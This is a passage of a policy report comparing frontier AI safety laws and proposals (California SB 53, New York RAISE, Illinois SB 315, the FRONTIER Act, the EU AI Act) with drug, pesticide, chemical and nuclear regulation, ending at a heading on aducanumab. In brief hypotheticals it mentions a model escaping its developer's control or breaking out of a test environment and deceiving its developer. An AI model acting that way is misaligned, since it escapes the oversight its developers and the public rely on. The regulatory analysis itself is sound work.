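A third group doubts that any agency is ready to approve AI models, but does not want to leave developers unchecked in the meantime. They argue that nobody in government yet knows what adequate testing of a model looks like, so a law that prescribed tests today would probably prescribe the wrong ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may lock in methods that do not work if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. This group would let developers design their own safety practices, make them disclose the evidence behind those practices, and give public bodies the means to check it. Most versions of the proposal add penalties for false statements and a power to intervene in an emergency.

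People who disagree on most other questions support some form of this approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety plans and follow them. Singer and colleagues treat California's law as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Starting this way leaves room for an approval agency later, once officials have evidence to work from.

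### Publishing a plan and keeping to it

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. Legislators later amended it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Illinois enacted SB 315, modelled on the other two laws, in July 2026. All three laws place their heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

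Such a developer must publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. In California, according to the law firm ZwillGen, the plan covers how the developer assesses its models for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects its systems and governs itself. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This could happen, for example, if a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

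The developer also has to publish a transparency report with each new model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York requires every covered developer to provide a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, and the intended uses and any restrictions, none of which concerns testing. Under the engrossed (pre-signature) text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

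All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. They also ban large developers from misstating whether they follow their own plans. California and Illinois exempt good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exception to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. For the smallest company in the top category, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

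The plan probably matters more than the fine, because it turns a developer's intentions into commitments that a state can enforce. The developer that gave its model one attempt at each of fifty break-in exercises has broken the law if its plan promised a hundred attempts with an intruder's usual tools. If the plan promised only "rigorous testing for cyber risk", it probably hasn't, so a cautious lawyer will advise the company to keep the plan vague. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in these plans among the choices that California still has to make. New York could settle the question by regulation. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that an office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write regulations to implement the act. If that office specified how many attempts a cyber test needs, it would decide what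 counts as adequate testing for every developer at once.

These laws are supposed to build up evidence, but they leave out some near misses, which are exactly what a regulator would want to study. Under the Illinois text, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. California also narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. If a model broke out of a test environment and got into another company's database without hurting anyone, its developer might have nothing to report unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

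### From audits to licensed verifiers

California's SB 53 leaves out the outside audits that earlier proposals in the state included (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*). Illinois is the first state to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Its audits start on 1 January 2028, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). Under the engrossed text of the Illinois bill, the auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

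Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor mainly verifies whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which largely means publishing a plan and following it. A developer that promised only one attempt per exercise would pass if it made that one attempt. The auditor must also provide "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, which is hard to do without judging whether they are any good, so an Illinois audit could partly become an adequacy review.

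Under the federal FRONTIER Act, adequacy would be the main question. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after releasing the broader draft it came from, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Large developers would publish plans and undergo yearly compliance audits, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an independent verification organisation for continuing assessment. OpenAI endorsed the bill's third-party reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

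The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an assessment as a review of "the adequacy" of the developer's plan, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation. The benchmark is whether mitigation ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $20 billion of benefits and thinks a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 20, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. The result changes at 1 in 50, but a verifier has no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate whether a model's risk is above or below that level. The benchmark also compares totals, so a very useful model could pass even if one more cheap safeguard would halve the risk.

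To get a licence, a would-be verifier would submit its benchmarks and methods to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have to find that "every element" of the submission was adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assessed met the benchmark. Making that finding would require knowing what adequate AI testing looks like, but this approach starts from the premise that no official knows that. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, then relies on the Under Secretary to write the rules for safety plans and to license and oversee the verifiers.

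The July bill provides for adequacy review without the veto that defines approval regulation. A verifier that found the mitigation inadequate could recommend corrective action but could not hold the model back. It would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would then have 72 hours to do so. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An order would last 45 days on a preliminary determination or 90 days on a full written finding, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the developer asked for a hearing. Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe only through these orders. That would partly address the Center for American Progress's concern that a president could pull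 models at will, although officials could still cite some other ground.

Trahan published a revised bill in November, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. Verifiers would therefore have to set more of the standards themselves. The July version would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 on these subjects. The revision would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might face an Illinois audit and a federal assessment in the same year.

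### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of any regime in this group. Developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Under its safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model. The developer also brings in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

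Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. Either way, officials may have to review an evaluation's adequacy by deciding whether it reflected the state of the art. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

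Developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission could later judge their testing inadequate and take the model off the market. That risk gives them some of a drug company's incentive to test well. The incentive is weaker because a developer earns money until the Commission acts. If the developer has let people download the model's weights, a withdrawal will not get those copies back.

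The equivalent in Washington is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a list of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Anthropic and OpenAI had already arranged for outside assessors to work inside their companies. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, the auditors can check little except whether each company does what it says it does. Whoever writes the standards will decide how much control is enough, but a company that falls short will have broken only a voluntary commitment.

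### Honest reports of poor tests

Critics of this approach complain that a company can publish a thin plan, follow it and truthfully report weak tests without breaking any rule. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment with them. The complaint is strong against the state laws but weaker against the FRONTIER Act and the EU rules, under which somebody judges whether the testing was good enough.

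Supporters can reply that publication lets outside researchers expose a thin plan, which embarrasses the company and shows legislators what to fix. How well this works depends on how much the researchers can see. Developers may redact whatever they need to protect trade secrets or security, and Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests. The July FRONTIER bill would also have kept verifiers' reports from the public, according to PolicyRisk. The Illinois audit requirement does not start until January 2028, so the evidence may arrive after several more generations of models.

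Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. If a developer saves only the results of tests its model passed, a verifier with access to every file will still not see the failures. Requiring developers to log every evaluation as they run it would cost them little and make the verifier's access far more useful.

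The other common objection is that developers choose and pay the people who check them. The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The July FRONTIER bill would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report on it every year. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had assessed fell short of the benchmark, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

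Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Outcomes are a poor guide when catastrophes are rare. Suppose that the models a lax verifier checks have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those a strict verifier checks have a 0.2 per cent chance. After ten years, the lax verifier would have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, against 98 per cent for the strict one. Developers could choose the lax verifier for a decade, and the results would probably not reveal the difference. The July bill would also have given verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except over deaths and serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a different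 framework, argues that liability for severe harm would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. It would presumably do the same for a verifier's.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly moved some factories to a system that assigned them an auditor, paid the auditor from a common pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. Congress could similarly have the Commerce Department assign verifiers to AI developers and pay the verifiers from a levy on the industry.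 Repeat checks would be harder to copy, because a second team can measure the same chimney with an instrument that everyone trusts, but a second verifier that reran a weak AI evaluation would get the same reassuring answer as the first.

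## Who has to prove what, and what happens when evidence is missing

Even an honest verifier will sometimes be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous. Whether the developer may release the model then depends on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses when the evidence is unclear. It also depends on the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win.

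A law that puts the burden of proof on the agency can be stricter than one that puts it on the developer, depending on how much each has to prove. Suppose an agency's reviewers have read all the evidence and think a model is 60 per cent likely to be safe. If the developer has to show that the model is more likely safe than not, it succeeds, but if it has to show with 95 per cent confidence that the model is safe, it fails. If the agency has to show that the model is more likely dangerous than not, it fails, because its reviewers put the chance of danger at only 40 per cent. But if the agency has to show only a one-in-five chance of danger, it succeeds.

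### Drugs, pesticides and reactors

Congress gave the FDA several grounds for refusing a drug, and most of them do not require a finding of harm. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA must refuse if the company's studies lack "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. It must also refuse if the results show the drug is unsafe, if they "do not show" that it is safe, or if the agency has "insufficient information" to tell. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration* (1975), a federal appeals court confirmed that the sponsor must show that the drug is safe and effective.

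The phrase "all methods reasonably applicable" also makes the requirement stricter as testing methods improve. A set of tests that was adequate in 1990 may not be adequate now, because better ones exist. If an AI law used the same wording, a developer that gave its model one attempt at each exercise and no tools would violate it once more thorough testing had become practical. But AI testing methods change every few months, so developers and officials would often disagree about which were "reasonably applicable".

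Since 1962, Congress has required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which means adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that it does. The FDA may accept a single trial of this kind if other evidence confirms it. When one maker of drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid offered no adequate and well-controlled studies, the FDA withdrew its approvals without having to prove that the drugs were ineffective. The company argued that the 1962 law exempted its products, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in 1973.

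Pesticide law uses a different test. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*, nobody may sell a pesticide that the EPA has not registered, and the applicant has to show that ordinary use will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". Whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide, so a fairly dangerous product can pass if farmers badly need it. The company still bears the burden of proof after registration. The Justice Department stated in a court brief that the burden rests "at all times" on the registrant.

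A dispute over two insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, depended on this rule. In 1975 the EPA wanted to suspend them while it went through the longer process of cancelling their registrations. An administrative law judge looked for proof of danger and advised against suspension, having been unable to find that the chemicals conclusively caused cancer in laboratory animals. Russell Train, the EPA's Administrator, had the same evidence but overruled the judge and suspended most uses. The Environmental Law Reporter (1976) explains that Train thought the registrant had to prove safety, although the EPA still had to find that the likely harm to people outweighed the benefits.

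An appeals court upheld the suspension in 1976. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the EPA first has to make a prima facie case, which means producing enough evidence of a hazard to require an answer. It had done so with animal studies and with residues in human food and tissue. The registrant then had to show that the pesticide was safe, and failed.

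The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires whoever proposes an order to justify it, but the court held that the registrant could still bear the burden. *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977), in the Environmental Law Reporter, recounts the court's two reasons. The court read the act as allowing this, and it found that Congress had in any case amended the pesticide law in 1964 to put the burden on registrants. The Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Greenwich Collieries* undermined that reading of the act, but Congress can still shift the burden by statute. If Congress wants AI developers to bear the burden in formal hearings about models they have already released, it should write that into the law.

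The NRC requires "reasonable assurance" that a reactor will adequately protect public health and safety. The National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023) explains that an applicant must provide this with detailed analyses backed by test data. The NRC's rule on hearings, 10 CFR 2.325, puts the burden of proof on "the applicant or the proponent of an order" unless the presiding officer decides otherwise. When NRC staff propose an order changing a licensed plant, they are the proponent, so they normally bear the burden. The NRC can require such a change if it is needed for adequate protection or if its benefits justify its cost. After approval, a power company is therefore in a more secure position than a pesticide maker.

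Reasonable assurance has no numerical threshold. In a 2009 case about the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commission refused to equate it with 95 per cent confidence and relied instead on technical judgement and compliance with its rules. An applicant can still be turned down for leaving questions unanswered. The NRC ended its review of a small reactor from the start-up Oklo because the company had not responded adequately to requests for information. The agency did not find the design unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again.

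### When the agency does not answer

Sometimes the agency runs out of time. Under the 1938 drug law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected or postponed the date to as late as 180 days after filing. This gave the FDA a reason to find fault with an application it had not finished reading, and its reviewer held up thalidomide by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. Since 1962, a company has had to wait for the FDA to approve its drug.

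The FDA still has a 60-day deadline, but it is now for deciding whether an application is complete enough to review, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of federal rules. A 180-day period for the review itself then begins. If the FDA misses the 180-day deadline, the company can complain or sue, but it cannot start selling the drug.

The 1962 law also made it easier to remove a drug. *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, a 1970 appeals court decision, recounts that under the 1938 law the FDA could suspend an application already in effect only if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact. American AI developers face something similar today, since the government can penalise false statements and may step in if it sees a danger. The amended drug act, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), also lets the FDA withdraw approval when new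 evidence or new test methods show that a drug "is not shown to be safe". A drug can therefore lose its approval because a better test has cast doubt on an older one.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could make a new industrial chemical without first proving it safe or even testing it. The company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand, and it could start production if the EPA took no action in time. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites an EPA estimate that only about 15 per cent of these notices included any health or safety test data. For the rest, EPA staff mostly predicted toxicity from chemicals with a similar structure.

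The EPA had even more trouble with chemicals already on the market. To require tests, it generally had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that large quantities were reaching people or the environment, and it had to write a regulation each time. Showing a risk is difficult without test data, so the EPA had difficulty compelling companies that had done little testing to do more. The GAO found that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. In 1998 the EPA found that, of the chemicals companies made or imported in the largest volumes, 43 per cent had no public data from basic toxicity tests and only 7 per cent had a full set.

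Congress amended the act in 2016. The EPA must now decide on every new chemical before production starts, and it must restrict or prohibit the chemical if it has too little information to judge the risk, so missing data now count against the company. The EPA can also now order tests without first writing a regulation. But a company still does not have to send a standard set of tests with its notice, so the amendment does not guarantee that the EPA will have more data.

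AI developers test far more than chemical makers did, partly because they want to know what their models can do. The chemical record is therefore a poor guide to how much they would test under a similar rule. It is more useful as a warning that they may avoid certain tests. If an agency has to prove danger using the developer's own results, a developer that suspects its model could help build a weapon faces less legal risk if it doesn't test for that.

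### Ten models under three rules

Suppose developers want to release ten models, eight of them safe and two dangerous. Tests correctly identify five of the safe models and one of the dangerous ones. The results for the other four, three safe and one dangerous, are inconclusive.

If developers must show safety first, the agency allows the release of only the five models found safe in testing. If the agency must prove danger, it can block only the one found dangerous. Under a third rule, a model can be released unless the agency objects by a deadline. We assume that under this rule the agency can object to any model whose safety is unproven, but only if it has finished reviewing that model by the deadline.

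| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must show safety first | 0 | 3 |
| The agency must object in time, and finishes every review | 0 | 3 |
| The agency must object in time, and finishes half, chosen at random | 1 on average | 1.5 on average |
| The agency must object in time, and finishes none | 2 | 0 |
| The agency must prove danger | 1 | 0 |

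The deadline rule can be as strict as drug law or weaker than a rule that requires proof of danger, depending on how many reviewers the agency has. If the agency finished no reviews, even the model that failed its tests would be released. An agency that can finish only five of the ten reviews gets the same result as one that finishes them all, if it reviews the failed model and the four unclear ones. To pick those five, it needs to see every developer's results early enough to sort them.

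Whether to hold back the four unclear models depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier example, a safe model is worth $100 million and a dangerous one does $1.9 billion of harm. Holding all four back loses $300 million from the three safe models and avoids $1.9 billion of harm from the dangerous one, so the agency should hold them. If only one unclear model in forty were dangerous, holding all forty would lose $3.9 billion to avoid the same harm, and the agency should allow their release. The break-even point is one dangerous model in twenty. It would be lower if holding a model back only delayed it, since a delay usually costs less than losing the model.

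These counts assume that developers run the same tests under every rule, but a veto gives developers with unclear results a reason to test again. If better tests cleared two of the three safe models, only one would remain blocked. If the agency must prove danger, a developer might skip the test that caught its dangerous model, and both dangerous models would be released. The difference between the rules is therefore probably larger than the table shows, at least where developers can afford an extra test and it can settle the question.

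### The burden in the AI bills

*The FRONTIER Act* (July 2026 text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office) puts the burden of proof on the government when a developer contests a provisional emergency order. The developer has ten days to request a hearing after the Commerce Secretary issues the order. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order", but the bill does not define adequate evidence. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the same official must provide the evidence and decide whether it is adequate.

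The bill's definitions lighten the burden further. The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarises as a "present or impending" one. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster. Read literally, this means the Secretary could stop a model that had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, if 1 per cent counts as material. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more than this. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a similar problem in cybersecurity, where the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years after Congress passed a law on reporting critical incidents.

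Missing evidence would hurt the government more as time passed. The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on incomplete tests, but could not repeat it against the same activity without materially different facts. The Secretary would also need a new finding for each renewal of a 90-day final order. A developer could wait for the order to lapse without proving anything about its model. The government's one useful response, at least with the largest developers, would be for the Under Secretary to require an extra assessment from an independent verification organisation to check earlier findings.

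The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would put the risk of unclear evidence on the developer. The standard of proof would determine how strict this is in practice. A regulator that approved every model without clear signs of danger would approve all four unclear models in the example, including the dangerous one. Requiring approval would then catch no more of the dangerous models than a rule requiring the agency to prove danger, although the regulator could still see the results first.

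The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches. Developers would have to meet safety standards, but nothing would be blocked unless the Secretary acted. Since government evaluators would do much of the testing, the bill's final version should make clear what happens when their results are inconclusive. The weaker framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised sets a deadline for CAISI, much as the 1938 drug law did for the FDA. But it gives CAISI less power, because the FDA could refuse a drug if it finished its review in time.

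If courts treated models as speech, the FRONTIER approach would meet the burden-of-proof requirement in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a film-licensing case, but not the requirement that the government go to court promptly. Under the July bill, the developer would have to sue, and it could do so only after the Secretary had issued a final order, except on constitutional claims.

### How far courts defer to an agency

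When a company challenges a refusal, judges rarely reassess the scientific evidence themselves. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, ending the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading. Judges still review an agency's scientific findings more leniently, usually asking whether its reasoning was arbitrary. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court held that judges should defer most when the NRC makes predictions at the frontiers of science, and *Loper Bright* left that decision in place.

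A 2025 Supreme Court decision, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, is closer to the dispute that an AI developer might bring. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that, after they applied, the FDA changed its mind about which studies it wanted. The Court unanimously rejected most of that complaint. An agency therefore has some room to develop its view of adequate testing as it reviews applications, and an AI regulator would need that room. But an agency cannot mislead applicants about what it will require, so published guidance would still give developers some protection.

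The July FRONTIER bill would apply this lenient standard to final orders, so a judge could set one aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges would decide for themselves what "imminent" means, but they would probably defer to the Secretary on whether an evaluation showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, if the Secretary explained the conclusion and addressed contrary evidence.

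### What evidence would favour each rule

The most useful number would be the share of models with unclear test results that turn out to be dangerous. An agency could estimate it by retesting such models a year later, with better methods and more attempts. In the example, making developers show safety first is worthwhile if the share is above one in twenty. If retesting hardly ever uncovered a dangerous ability, there would be a good case for making the agency prove danger instead. Developers would then also need a separate duty to run and report tests, so that they could not benefit from ignorance.

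The case for making developers prove safety before release also depends on whether more testing can resolve doubts about a model. If a few more weeks of work usually produce a clear answer, blocking the model in the meantime does little harm. If no available test can show that a model is safe, the rule amounts to a ban, and Congress should decide openly whether to impose one.

Who should have to prove safety also depends on how easily a developer can undo a release. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, Congress could reasonably make developers prove safety before they publish the weights of a highly capable model. It could still make the agency justify stopping a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off within minutes of discovering a problem. However, switching the model off would not undo an attack it had already helped with.

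A rule that lets developers go ahead once a deadline passes makes sense only if the agency has shown it can meet deadlines. The GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA typically completed its reviews of new chemicals within 90 days less than 10 per cent of the time. If the EPA had still been under such a rule, as it was before 2016, it would have had to either object to most of the remaining chemicals before finishing its reviews or let companies start making them.

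## Whether reviewers catch weak testing: the FDA's review of a new drug

An agency can meet every deadline and still approve a product based on a bad test. The FDA's record is a good source of evidence on how often that happens, because it publishes its reviewers' reports on the drugs it approves and outside researchers have studied its decisions for decades.

### From the first human trial to a decision

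Suppose a company has a new migraine pill that seems to work in animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA its animal results, a description of how it makes the pill and a plan for the first trial. It must then wait 30 days, during which FDA staff can put the trial on hold if they think volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot programme in which academic medical centres and research contractors would help companies prepare these first plans, partly to reduce the number of holds (FDA, 2026).

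The most important meeting usually comes after the Phase II trials, when the company and the FDA discuss the large Phase III trials that will supply most of the evidence. FDA staff may object, for example, that the company's scale for measuring pain is unreliable, or that a twelve-week trial is too short for a pill that people will take for years. The company can also ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews the whole trial plan and may agree to it in writing. After the trial starts, the FDA can abandon that agreement without the company's consent only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue that affects whether the drug is safe or effective.

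The company also has to name its main outcome and its method of analysis in advance. If it could measure 20 unrelated outcomes and pick the best result afterwards, a useless pill would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing on at least one, even with the usual 2.5 per cent threshold for each.

After the trials, the company submits a dossier containing the average results, each patient's results, and the full records of anyone who died or left a trial because of a side effect. The FDA can refuse to file a dossier that is too incomplete to review. In February 2026 it refused to file Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine because the company had compared the vaccine with a standard-dose one rather than with the stronger vaccines recommended for older people. Moderna replied that FDA staff had called that comparison acceptable before the trial began. The agency soon agreed to review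 the vaccine, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported. Companies can't rely much on early advice from staff if senior officials can reopen the question after the trial.

After a company files its application, specialists in different fields each write their own review. A doctor judges whether the benefits justify the side effects, toxicologists go through the animal studies, and chemists check that the company can make every batch the same way. A statistician reruns the company's analysis on the patient-level data. Suppose 80 patients stopped taking the drug, mostly because it did nothing for them, and the company left them out of its results. The statistician can count them as failures and check whether the drug still shows a benefit, which would be impossible with only a summary.

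Inspectors visit some of the clinics and compare patients' original records with the data the company submitted. They also visit factories, though under a 2026 pilot some low-risk sites get a one-day screening visit. The FDA had completed 46 of these visits by June, according to *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (Turow, 2026). That month the agency wrote to several Chinese testing laboratories about falsified data, RAPS reported.

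In a difficult case, the FDA may ask a committee of outside experts to question the company and the agency's reviewers in public and then vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote, and in 2019 Audrey Zhang and colleagues found that it had departed from about 22 per cent of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, usually to be stricter. After the meeting, the agency either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the application's faults and usually suggests how to fix them. The company can run another trial and apply again, or give up.

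### Thalidomide

Much of this process dates from the thalidomide case. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. Thalidomide was already popular in Europe, and the review looked like an easy first assignment.

Kelsey found that many of the company's clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. The company also had too little data on how the body absorbed the drug and on the drug's long-term effects. In November Kelsey declared the application incomplete, which stopped it from taking effect automatically after 60 days. The company sent more data, which Kelsey also found inadequate.

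In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking thalidomide for months. She asked the company what it knew. In May she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, because she thought a drug that damaged an adult's nerves might harm a fetus. The company contacted the FDA about 50 times to press for a decision and complained to Kelsey's superiors. In November a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to birth defects, and the German manufacturer withdrew it. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962.

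Kelsey recognised that the company had not done the tests needed to call thalidomide safe, and she kept asking for them, even though nothing in the dossier showed that the drug caused birth defects.

Kelsey's review also didn't prevent all harm in the United States. While it was under way, Richardson-Merrell gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors for what it described as research. About 20,000 patients took them, and the FDA later identified 17 American children with birth defects linked to the drug. The company hadn't needed the agency's permission to distribute the tablets. Congress closed that gap in 1962. The SAFE AI Act would close a similar gap by having models tested before developers use them internally.

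### What makes a trial adequate

Since 1962, drug companies have had to provide "adequate and well-controlled" investigations, and a federal regulation, 21 CFR 314.126, explains what counts as one. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, describes the aim as separating the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients better.

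Many migraines clear up by themselves, so a trial of the migraine pill needs a control group, which might take a placebo, an existing drug or a different dose. The company should make the groups comparable, usually by assigning patients at random, and where possible keep patients and doctors from knowing who is taking what. The trial also needs a clear written plan, a reliable measure of pain and a sound statistical analysis. The regulation allows comparisons with past patients, but the FDA finds these convincing mainly when doctors know how the disease normally develops and the drug's effect is very large.

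A trial can have all these features on paper and still fail. The FDA gives the example of a drug with such noticeable effects that patients can guess which group they are in. If the trial measures how far they walk in six minutes, those who guess they are on the drug may try harder.

A sloppy trial usually makes it harder for a company to prove that its drug works, because unreliable measurements can hide a real benefit. They can also hide side effects, which helps the company. An AI developer trying to show that its model cannot break into networks would benefit from sloppy testing in the same way, since a flawed test can make the model look safer than it is. Drug reviewers face a similar problem in trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. The FDA warns that similar results could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did, so reviewers need other reasons to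 believe that the old drug worked in that trial.

### Why the FDA wanted two trials

In its 2019 draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, the FDA interpreted the law as generally requiring at least two adequate trials, "each convincing on its own". A useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance, or 1 in 40, of passing one trial by luck. Its chance of passing two is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600 (0.0625 per cent in Garrett's 2026 *Doubling down on a single study approach to FDA approval*). Berry Consultants' *The Rumored Shift to a One Trial Standard for FDA Substantial Evidence* points out that a single trial could offer the same protection only if the FDA tightened its threshold to 0.0625 per cent. Such a trial would need nearly twice as many patients as an ordinary one to have the same chance of detecting a real benefit.

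The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the drugs tested are useless, so a second trial helps most when there was little reason to expect the drug to work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug nine times in ten. If the FDA asks for one trial, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so one approved drug in five is useless. If it asks for two, 81 working drugs pass and probably no more than one useless one. But if 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, one trial is enough to keep the useless share below 3 per cent.

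Multiplying the two chances together also assumes that only bad luck can mislead a trial. If the pain score is faulty, it will be faulty in both trials. The FDA therefore considers two trials with different designs more persuasive than two with the same design.

### Aducanumab

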